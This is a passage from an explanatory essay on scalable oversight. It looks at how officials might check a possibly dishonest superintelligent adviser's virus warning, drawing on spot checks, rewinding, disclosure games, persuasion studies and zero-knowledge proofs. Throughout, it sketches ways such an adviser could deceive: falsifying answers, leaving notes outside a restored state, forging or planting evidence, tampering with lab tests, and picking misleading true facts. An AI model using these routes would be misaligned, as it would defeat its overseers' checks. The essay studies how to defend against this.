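The proof of Shamir's theorem doesn't relativize, and the toy example suggests why. The question was about x and y equal to 0 or 1, but the verifier caught the lie by calculating g(5, 7), which it could do because a formula has a value there too. A laboratory can test sample 3 or sample 4, but there is no sample 3.7. Chen and colleagues show that a single query can be enough when an oracle can answer such in-between questions because a suitable polynomial describes it, but police searches don't have that structure.

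There is also a general limit: no interactive proof system can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle, a result Chen and colleagues attribute to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. For example, a prover might claim that an odd number of a million samples are infected. If the true number is even, the prover only has to misreport one sample to make the claim look right, so the verifier must test most of the samples to have a good chance of catching the false report. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that such limits apply even if the dishonest prover has only modest computing power. Debate between two AI systems avoids the problem, but only by assuming that one of them is truthful.

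### Robust and fragile claims

Chen and colleagues avoid the limit by considering only robust claims, which remain true even if a few of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose 60% of a million samples are infected, and the claim is that more than half are. At least 100,000 results, or 10% of the total, would have to change to make that claim false. A fragile claim, like the one about an odd number, can become false if a single result changes.

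In outline, their protocol for robust claims works like this:

1. The prover fixes a list of every question to the oracle and the answer it says the oracle gives.
2. The prover proves that the conclusion follows from the list. This step is pure computation, so the verifier needs no oracle.
3. The verifier picks entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle.

A robust conclusion can survive a few wrong answers, so if it is false, a large share of the list must be wrong. Suppose that share is at least 5%. Each random check then has at most a 95% chance of missing the errors, so 90 checks catch the lie with a probability of at least 1 − 0.95^90, or about 99%. If the conclusion instead depends on a single answer in a list of a million, the same 90 checks catch the lie with a probability of only 0.009%.

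| Wrong answers needed for a false claim, out of a million | Chance that 90 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | 99% | 90 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 60% | about 460 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 9% | about 4,600 |
| 1 | 0.009% | 990,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of answers that must be wrong, not on the length of the list. If that share is 5%, 90 checks are enough whether the list has a million answers or a billion.

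In the earlier example, a warning from an adviser with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 was about 8% likely to be true. If officials could put that warning into robust form and it passed 90 checks, the likelihood ratio would be about 100 and the probability would rise to 90%. But if the warning depended on one answer in a million, passing 90 checks would leave the probability at 8%.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers isn't worth much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with unreliable answers, but not with a claim that depends on one fact in an unknown place. For example, ten laboratories can confirm what is in a vial, but that doesn't help if nobody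 knows which of a million vials to send them.

Some fragile claims are still easy to check. If the adviser says that one vial in a million contains the virus, and says which one, a single test is enough. Computer scientists call such a vial a witness. Checking is hard when nobody points out the answer that the claim depends on, and a dishonest adviser won't point out the one it has falsified.

### Rewinding the prover

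Spot checks fail if the prover can change its list after hearing the questions. One of the protocols from Chen and colleagues prevents this with cryptography. The prover first sends a short digital fingerprint of the list, and can't alter the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint. This is secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography. Guan and colleagues doubt that relying on this is wise. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would refute a long-standing assumption about hard problems and allow a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. A superintelligence would be more likely than anyone else to find a working attack.

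Their alternative relies on the prover being a program. The verifier saves a copy of the program's state after the program has settled on its list, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover can't adjust its answers to fit one another, because the restored state contains no record of the earlier questions.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on 50 images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels at a time and identified the digit correctly in 59.4% of these views. The prover had to show that a majority of an image's views favoured a given digit, and the number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million (2^26). The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, and only 80 with the largest number of views. About 31% of the classifier's answers would have had to be wrong to change the result, so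 each random check had at most a 69% chance of missing a false claim. The chance that all 76 checks would miss it is below one in a trillion.

The experiment shows that the protocol requires little work from the verifier, but not that the verifier needed the protocol. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have found a simple majority by sampling about as many views without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more than count the answers. Guan and colleagues also selected images whose majorities were robust, so the experiment doesn't show how common robust tasks are. The prover's work took about 60 times as long as simply computing the answer.

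Rewinding also requires that the prover keep no memory outside the state the verifier restores. If it can leave a note on another server, it can find out what the verifier asked before and adjust its answers. Officials might meet this condition with an adviser on an isolated machine they control, but they would find it very hard to meet with one that already manages port traffic, because it could leave notes in many places.

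### The four parts of the virus warning

These protocols assume that the verifier knows which computation it wants checked but is too weak to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the verifier has no description of the computation. This applies to much of a warning, because there is no agreed procedure for deciding from shipping records whether there is a plot. The protocols also treat the oracle as fixed, so they do not protect against an adviser that can plant vials or tamper with the laboratory.

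The best evidence for the threat is a witness, such as an address the officials can check. If the adviser has no address to give, it may still have 10,000 records of purchases and journeys. If the officials can agree on a rule for what such records would have to show, and the conclusion would hold even with errors in 5% of them, they could check 90 records at random with the banks and carriers. If the case connects the group to the virus through only one phone number, the officials should check that number first, because the case fails if it is wrong.

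Part of the forecast can be robust. If the adviser estimates how fast the virus spreads from hundreds of laboratory measurements, a few bad ones will make little difference. But whether the group carries out the attack may depend on one person's decision, and officials have no oracle to consult about that decision before the person makes it.

Some deadlines rest on more evidence than others. Astronomers calculated the orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4 from more than 500 observations, so a few errors would hardly have changed the predicted date. The 72-hour deadline in the virus warning might come from a single intercepted message.

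The remedy is the hardest part to spot-check. Suppose the adviser lists a million combinations of milder measures and says every one would fail. If just one would work, the claim is false, but 90 random checks would almost certainly miss it. The opposite claim, that some milder plan would be enough, can be proved with a single example. Officials would therefore do better to ask other experts to propose such a plan than to sample the adviser's list.

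### Does Rice's theorem make verification impossible?

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, bases part of this argument on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not of how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

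No algorithm can correctly decide whether any given program is safe. For any program M, we can write a new program that simulates M and then does something dangerous if M finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so an infallible safety checker could tell whether any program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Every safety checker must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all, but an inspector may still be able to check the particular program in front of them. Similarly, no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic, but mathematicians could still check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An inspector can also reject every program that comes without a valid proof of safety. This rule excludes some safe programs, but it lets no unsafe program through as long as the definition of safety is right.

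Gumbau Mezquita accepts that verifying one fixed, finite system at one moment is possible in principle, but argues that it can be intractable, because in the worst case the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE. This is a serious obstacle for a verifier working alone, but by Shamir's theorem, a weak verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE with the help of a powerful prover, even an untrusted one.

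The paper's stronger objection is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next modification. A safety certificate may therefore no longer apply once the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita uses this against a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict advanced AI to systems that are finite and guaranteed to halt. Here too the result is about all possible modifications, so overseers could still demand a new proof before each particular change and forbid any change that lacks one, though this would block some harmless improvements.

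Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a warning about vials in a warehouse, because that isn't a claim about programs. It comes closer to applying to the warning about a hostile AI that has copied itself onto servers around the world, since no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever attack. But the adviser's claim has a deadline. If investigators knew a program's code and everything it would receive as input, they could determine whether it attacks within 72 hours by running a copy for as many steps as it would take in that time. In practice they would not know the inputs, which include whatever the AI finds on the internet over those three days.

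## Demanding evidence

Investigators can't run a copy of a group of people, as they could with a suspect program. To find out whether the group exists and what it plans, the officials have to ask the adviser for evidence.

### Cheap talk

Without evidence, the adviser's warning is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and the hearer cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a hearer can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests differ from the hearer's. In their model, the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the hearer learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

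Suppose a threat's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The officials want a response of matching strength, while the adviser wants one 10 points stronger. If the officials believed any number it gave, it would say 60 when the truth was 50. They know this, so they can't rely on exact numbers. But the adviser can still credibly tell them whether the threat is below or above 30. If it says "below", they respond at 15, and if it says "above", they respond at 65, the middle of each range. When the threat is at 20, the adviser would like a response of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it tells the truth. When the threat is at exactly 30, it would like a response of 40, which is equally close to 15 and 65, so the ranges meet there.

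Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) shows that in this example each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want, so fewer ranges fit when the gap is larger.

| How much stronger a response the adviser wants | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 |

If there is only one range, the officials learn nothing. They also learn nothing if the adviser wants the ports regardless of the facts, because it would then report a threat even if there were none.

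Even such an adviser could be informative about other questions. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Similarly, an adviser that wants emergency powers but doesn't care where it uses them could tell the truth about which of two ports is at greater risk. The officials would learn which port to check first, but not whether either was in danger.

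### When silence counts against the speaker

Evidence can be more informative than cheap talk because a speaker can't always produce it at will. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman hides, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

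Suppose products have grades from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each salesman can show a certificate of the grade or keep quiet. If buyers took silence to mean an average grade of 5.5, everyone with a 6 or better would show the certificate. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only those with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs.

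The argument depends on several assumptions, and most of them are false in the virus case. The officials therefore can't use it to conclude from a refusal to show evidence that the adviser has none.

| Assumption | In the virus case |
|---|---|
| The speaker can hide facts but not invent them | Fails for records the adviser could forge, and holds better for objects in other people's hands |
| The hearer can tell when the speaker is hiding something | Fails: the adviser may have inferred the plot from purchases and have no address to give |
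| Showing evidence costs nothing | Fails in part: a virus's genetic sequence could help someone else to build it |
| The hearer can take in all the evidence | Fails: there may be millions of records |
| The hearer knows what the speaker wants | Holds in part: the officials see the request but not the aims behind it |

*Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, covers two of these failures. Silence no longer implies the worst if disclosure is costly or if the speaker may have no information. Silence can even accompany good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

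The more often an honest adviser would have evidence to show, the more the adviser's silence should count against its claim. For the officials who think the threat is 47% likely to be real, suppose the adviser could name a location for 80% of real threats and would name one for 10% of false alarms. If it names none, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, and the probability falls to 16%. If it could name a location for only 20% of real threats, its silence would lower the probability only to 44%. Officials should therefore ask it, well before any emergency, what evidence it would expect to have for each kind of threat. An adviser that has said it can usually trace a laboratory to a building will find it harder to explain later why it can't trace a particular one.

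### Who should choose what to check

The police won't have time to check everything, so someone has to decide what they check. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a listener who can check only one fact in a speaker's case. The speaker always wants the listener to say yes, but the listener wants to do so only when the facts justify it.

One of their examples fits the virus warning. Suppose the adviser's case has three leads: the group rented a warehouse, bought a fermenter and paid a virologist. Each lead independently has a 50% chance of being true. The officials should act only if at least two are true, and the police can check only one.

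If the adviser picks which lead the police check, it will pick a true one whenever it has one. The officials will then act wrongly in the three of eight equally likely cases where exactly one lead is true, an error rate of 37.5%. Suppose instead that the adviser must name two leads that it says are true, and a coin toss decides which of them the police check. An adviser with two true leads always passes, but one with a single true lead passes only half the time, so the error rate falls to 3 in 16, or about 19%. Glazer and Rubinstein show that no other rule does better in this example.

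The coin helps because the adviser must commit itself before it knows where the police will look, as in the spot checks of a long list. It also makes it harder to stage evidence, because a dishonest adviser that can't predict which lead the police will check has to make every lead convincing, instead of putting all its effort into one warehouse.

Officials can sometimes safely let the adviser choose which evidence the police check, but only if they apply a stricter test. Suppose there are two leads, each with a strength anywhere from 0 to 100, and the officials should act if the strengths add up to at least 100. If the police check one lead without consulting the adviser and the officials act when it scores 50 or more, they are wrong 25% of the time. If the adviser picks the stronger lead and the officials keep the bar at 50, they are still wrong 25% of the time. Raising the bar to 67 cuts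 the error rate to about 17%, the lowest possible. Officials should therefore set a higher bar for a lead the adviser chose than for one the police found without the adviser's help.

In both examples the listener sets the rule. The officials also have to keep to it, because a check is useless if they would take over the ports even if the claim failed it. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the check is infallible and that the speaker can't change the facts. Neither assumption is certain to hold with a superintelligence.

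### A location, a sample and a prediction

In the virus case, the officials could ask for a location, a sample and a dated prediction.

For a location, they should ask the adviser for every address it connects with the group, write the list down, and then draw lots for the order of the searches. The search teams shouldn't learn their destination through any system the adviser can read or alter. If the adviser knows only that the group is somewhere in a city, it can still say what a search should find there, such as deliveries of growth medium to a company with no customers.

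If a search finds vials, the police should divide the contents among several laboratories. Each would sequence the genetic material on machines the adviser has never had access to. Sequencing can show whether the vials contain a virus and whether it resembles any known one. Tests on cells can help show whether it is infectious. Neither can show who put the vials there, so officials would also want to know who rented the building and when.

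A prediction is useful only if the adviser can't make it come true. The adviser might predict that a suspect will collect a parcel at noon, and then send the parcel and a message asking the suspect to collect it. A better prediction concerns the delayed result of something that has already happened. Suppose the adviser says that a worker in the laboratory infected several neighbours last week, and that blood tests tomorrow will find antibodies to an unknown virus in at least two people on the worker's street. The adviser can't go back and infect them, and doctors can take the samples and test them offline.

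The prediction must also be unlikely to come true if the threat is not real. A prediction that somebody on the street will have a cough would not change the probability of the threat, because it would come true either way. If blood tests would give the predicted result half the time when the threat is real, but only once in 200 times when it is not, a success has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability of the threat from 47% to 99%. A failure lowers it to 31%.

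### True facts that mislead

A speaker can deceive people without lying, by making a true statement that omits part of the truth. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false, and deception as leaving the hearer with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

An adviser with access to vast amounts of data has many true facts to choose from. Suppose it searches the purchases of 10 million people, and one innocent person in 100,000 happens to have bought a fermenter, protective suits and a one-way ticket in the same month. About 100 innocent people would fit that description. The adviser could hand over a file on any of them, and the police would confirm every line. Even if one real plotter also fits, the chance that a given file is about the plotter is only about 1 in 101.

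Milgrom analyses a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the least favourable one he reported. For the virus file, the officials should ask how many people the adviser searched through and how many fit the same description. They could also write their own description first and have the banks, not the adviser, count the matches.

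Fabricated records are a different problem, because the individual facts are false. The adviser could write messages between plotters who don't exist, or change a date in a shipping database. An honest adviser could also pass on someone else's forgery. The police would find nothing wrong if they checked each line against the adviser's copy, so they need to see the original and know who has been able to alter it.

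### Persuasion without regard to truth

The third way to mislead is to use arguments that persuade equally well whether their claims are true or false. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters, provide evidence that this is already possible. In their first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed something non-political. Afterwards, people rated their agreement again. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. All four experiments together included 18,978 conversations, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

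The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 short of the AI, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held it to human length and speed. People were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation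 of 0.05). These are correlations, so they don't prove that swapping true claims for false ones would leave the effect unchanged, but they give officials little reason to trust their own sense of when a briefing is honest.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the officials have a 72-hour deadline, so they will decide while the effect is fresh.

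The participants in the experiment were members of the public making low-stakes choices, and they had no staff to check facts for them. Officials do have staff, so they can get the adviser's case in writing and divide its checkable claims among people who never talk to the adviser. The decision-makers would then see the results of the checks before the argument. This takes time, but it removes the speed and volume that gave the AI its advantage in the experiment.

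### Nuclear false alarms

Officers in charge of nuclear early warning have had to judge reports of imminent catastrophe within minutes. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers directly checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack, and none showed any missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

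On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's sensors showed no sign of a launch, and displays at different command posts showed different numbers. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a communications device. The device constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some zeros into twos. The false alarm happened again three days later.

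On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported this as a false alarm before he had proof. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellite system's error.

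In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked, and the fault lay in the equipment between them and the people reading the displays. An adviser that summarises all incoming intelligence for officials would be in the same position as that equipment. To catch its errors, the officials would need some sources that reach them by another route, such as a police chief who telephones them or a laboratory that sends its results on paper.

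Petrov had no second sensor when he made his report, so he relied on his judgment of what a real attack would look like. Such judgment is weaker protection against a liar. Sunlight on clouds caused Petrov's false alarm, so nobody had tailored the number of missiles to what a Soviet officer would find plausible, but a superintelligence could invent a plot that fits every expectation. The same judgment could also have led Petrov to dismiss a small but real attack. All three alarms were false, so they show that separate checks can stop a false alarm, but not how often such checks would reject a true one.

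### AI-found software flaws

AI systems now issue thousands of warnings about hidden security flaws in software. These are much easier to check than a warning about a virus, because a good report includes a working demonstration, such as a file that crashes the program when opened. The program's maintainers can run the demonstration on their own computer without trusting the sender. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises them to treat a report without a reproducible demonstration as only a candidate flaw.

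Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. It reports some of them to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and publishes a running count. Cornelißen and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) give the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
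| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid in that review | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

The 94.2% covers only the candidates that the firms had reviewed, a sixth of the total, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, criticises the project because the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen, who runs a smaller AI search for flaws, objects that VulnCheck ignores patches from maintainers who never answered the report of the flaw. Even by the higher count of 629 patches, maintainers had fixed only about one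 in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed candidates rose from 5,008 to 6,376, about 20 a day. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years. Anthropic also started sending reports without human review to projects that asked for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers.

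Some maintainers have found this time-consuming. Anthropic acknowledges that they used to get mostly "slop", or worthless reports written by language models, but says they now get high-quality ones. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has had more mixed results. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" Mythos findings to one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new service, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. In October curl began requiring low- and medium-severity reports to be made publicly because there were so many.

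A demonstration can prove that a flaw exists without showing how much it matters. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Similarly, finding vials in a freezer would prove that the threat exists, but not that catastrophe is imminent.

The time for checking is also shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. The officials have only three days for the virus. An adviser that sent them a thousand leads could exhaust their investigators even if every lead came with a good test, so they should limit the number of leads it may submit and make it rank them.

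### Could a superintelligence fake any evidence?

These demands can be useful even if a superintelligent adviser would try to fake whatever the officials ask for, because it might fail. If it were certain to succeed, finding the vials would mean nothing. Suppose, as before, that the police would find them 95% of the time if the threat were real. If the threat were not real and the police had a 50% chance of finding planted vials, a find would raise the probability of the threat from 47% to only 63%. If that chance were 1%, a find would raise it to 99%.

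The officials can estimate the chance that the adviser faked the evidence by listing what it would have to control. To forge an email, it may need access to only one server. To plant a freezer of unknown virus, it would need a laboratory to make the virus, someone to rent the warehouse and someone to deliver the vials, all before the police arrive. The adviser would have to pay or deceive these people, and any of them might talk. An adviser that already directs laboratories and delivery robots would need less help, so the officials should demand the evidence before they give it such control.

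The adviser might instead tamper with the test. If it controlled a laboratory's computers, it could make harmless vials look dangerous. The officials could guard against this by sending each laboratory ten labeled tubes, only one of them from the freezer, and keeping the key to the labels on paper. The adviser would then have to guess which result to falsify. With three laboratories and different labels for each, its chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,000, as long as nothing else in the tubes reveals which one came from the freezer.

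Old records are harder to fake than new ones. If a bank stored a backup offline a month before the warning, an adviser that invented the plot last week can't have changed it. To get a false payment into that backup, the adviser would have had to start the deception before the backup was made and foresee which records the officials would request. An archive can also make later changes to its online files detectable by giving outsiders a digital fingerprint of the files every day, since a changed file would no longer match its fingerprint. These measures don't stop an adviser that has been planning for years, but the officials can make its task harder by asking for kinds of records that nobody has asked for before.

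Evidence is also harder to fake if separate parties hold it. Suppose a real plot would leave matching records at a bank, a carrier, a chemical supplier, a telephone company and a customs office, and the adviser has a 10% chance of altering each party's records undetected. If these chances are independent, its chance of altering all five sets undetected is 1 in 100,000. But if all five parties keep their records with the same cloud provider, breaking into that provider may be enough, and the chance could be as high as 10%.

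The backlog of software flaws suggests that officials shouldn't assume anything stored online is independent evidence. Maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and an adviser could know of others that nobody had reported. Paper files, offline backups and the memories of the people who made the deliveries don't have those weaknesses. With 72 hours to act, the officials could use such backups only if someone had started making them before the warning.

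## Evidence that is too dangerous to show

For some threats, the most convincing evidence would also show people how to carry them out. If the adviser gave biologists the virus's full genetic sequence, they could judge how dangerous it was, but anyone who stole the file could try to build the virus. An honest adviser therefore has a reason to withhold such evidence, so it can be hard to distinguish from a dishonest adviser that has none.

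### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard requires no details, because a skilled group may only need to learn that something is possible. If a danger follows from unknown science, the warning itself could be an idea hazard. Singling out one dangerous possibility among many that are already public creates an attention hazard, because it saves an attacker the search. Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

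These hazards make it harder to infer deceit from silence. In the earlier example, the adviser's failure to name a location lowered the probability of the threat from 47% to 16%. Suppose the officials ask for the virus's sequence instead, and the same figures apply. If an honest adviser would withhold half of the sequences it had as too dangerous to share, a refusal would lower the probability only to 37%.

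But this excuse doesn't cover all the evidence. Nobody can learn how to make a virus from an address, a rental contract or a payment to a supplier. The dangerous evidence mostly supports the forecast, because it shows what the virus could do. The adviser can usually show the police that the group exists without revealing a recipe, so officials should still be suspicious if it won't name a location.

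### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it can show that a witness (data that would prove the statement) exists while keeping the witness secret. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with introducing such proofs in the 1980s. The colour-blind official's test with two balls works this way. The official already knows whether the balls have changed hands, so a right answer helps show that the balls differ but doesn't reveal which one is red.

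Glaser, Barak and Goldston give another example in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets in secret. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob picks nine of the pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
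3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets and accepts if the numbers are equal.

Bob sees only the sum of the bag's marble count and a random number he doesn't know, so he learns almost nothing about the bag. If the bags hold different numbers of marbles, Alice can pass only by preparing one uneven pair that hides the difference, and Bob will leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten. Running the test three times cuts her chance of passing to one in a thousand.

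Any mathematical proof can be turned into a zero-knowledge proof. The adviser could therefore prove that it knows a set of viral properties that would cause a pandemic in an agreed model, without revealing them. This would not prove that a real virus has those properties.

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a dangerous result. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits (its basic hardware units) that earlier estimates required. Google published a proof that it had the necessary circuits, or sequences of operations, but kept the circuits secret. The claim suited this method because a program could test the circuits on random inputs, without a laboratory.

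The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that need similar resources in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Gidney, who found the original improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Google's earlier papers contained the key ideas. He now favours open publication, partly because a secret solution attracts attention and because knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find. A proof that someone has a secret solution also lets criminals identify whom to coerce.

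Such proofs also depend on software, which a verifier must trust even if they no longer have to trust the experts. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had even more efficient circuits than Google's, though it had none. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stand.

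### Nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when they have to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads without learning how the warheads are designed. Earlier proposals put an electronic device, known as an information barrier, between the detector and the inspector, who sees only a pass or a fail. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector could use such a device to steal secrets, and the country could tamper with it to pass off harmless objects as warheads.

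In 2012 Glaser and colleagues proposed a system that never records the secret, and they developed it in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The inspectors first need a warhead they have good reason to think is genuine, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. The owner secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative of that warhead's neutron image. When the detectors then record a genuine warhead, its image and the negative add up to a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern.

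The owner might try to pair a fake with a negative made to match it. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use on the genuine warhead and which on the item under test. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating is also risky for the owner, because a mismatched negative can expose part of the design.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. A genuine pattern gave a flat result within the expected noise, and three of four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was borderline and needed more testing.

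This method could miss a fake made from the wrong isotopes (variants of an element). *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a test with slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies, and a filter of secret composition that masks the result. With molybdenum and tungsten standing in for plutonium isotopes, the test could detect a wrong mixture after about five minutes of measurement per object. A box-shaped fake looked the same as the genuine cylinder from the front, but rotating both objects revealed the difference. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) later reported distinguishing highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

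All these tests compare an object with one known to be genuine, and no such sample exists for a new virus. A comparison could show that two vials contain the same virus, but not that the virus is dangerous.

### The October 2026 impossibility result

Someone has to test an unknown virus to find out what it does. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that a zero-knowledge check is impossible for some claims that depend on an oracle, such as a laboratory test.

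One of their examples is a drug that an AI system has designed. A prospective business partner wants proof that the molecule has the claimed properties, which requires a laboratory test. The test requires a sample, but a sample would reveal the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret.

The proof uses a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, where 0 means that the molecule passed. The claim is that some molecule passes every test, and the secret is which one. A toy version has eight molecules and three tests:

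| Molecule | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **F** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| G | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Molecule F is the witness. With 100 tests, the table would have 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. The results are random, so the partner has practically no chance of finding an all-zero row without help. Once told which row to check, the partner could check it with only 100 tests.

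Suppose there were a protocol that convinced the partner without revealing the molecule. Now change the table so that F fails the second test and no molecule passes all three. A liar could proceed as follows:

1. The liar picks a molecule at random, say C.
2. The liar follows the honest prover's instructions, but pretends that C passed every test.
3. The partner receives exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if C really had passed.

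The two situations differ only in row C, so the partner can catch the lie only by testing C. A partner who reliably catches liars must therefore also test the secret molecule when the prover is honest. But the partner can't request that test without knowing which molecule it is.

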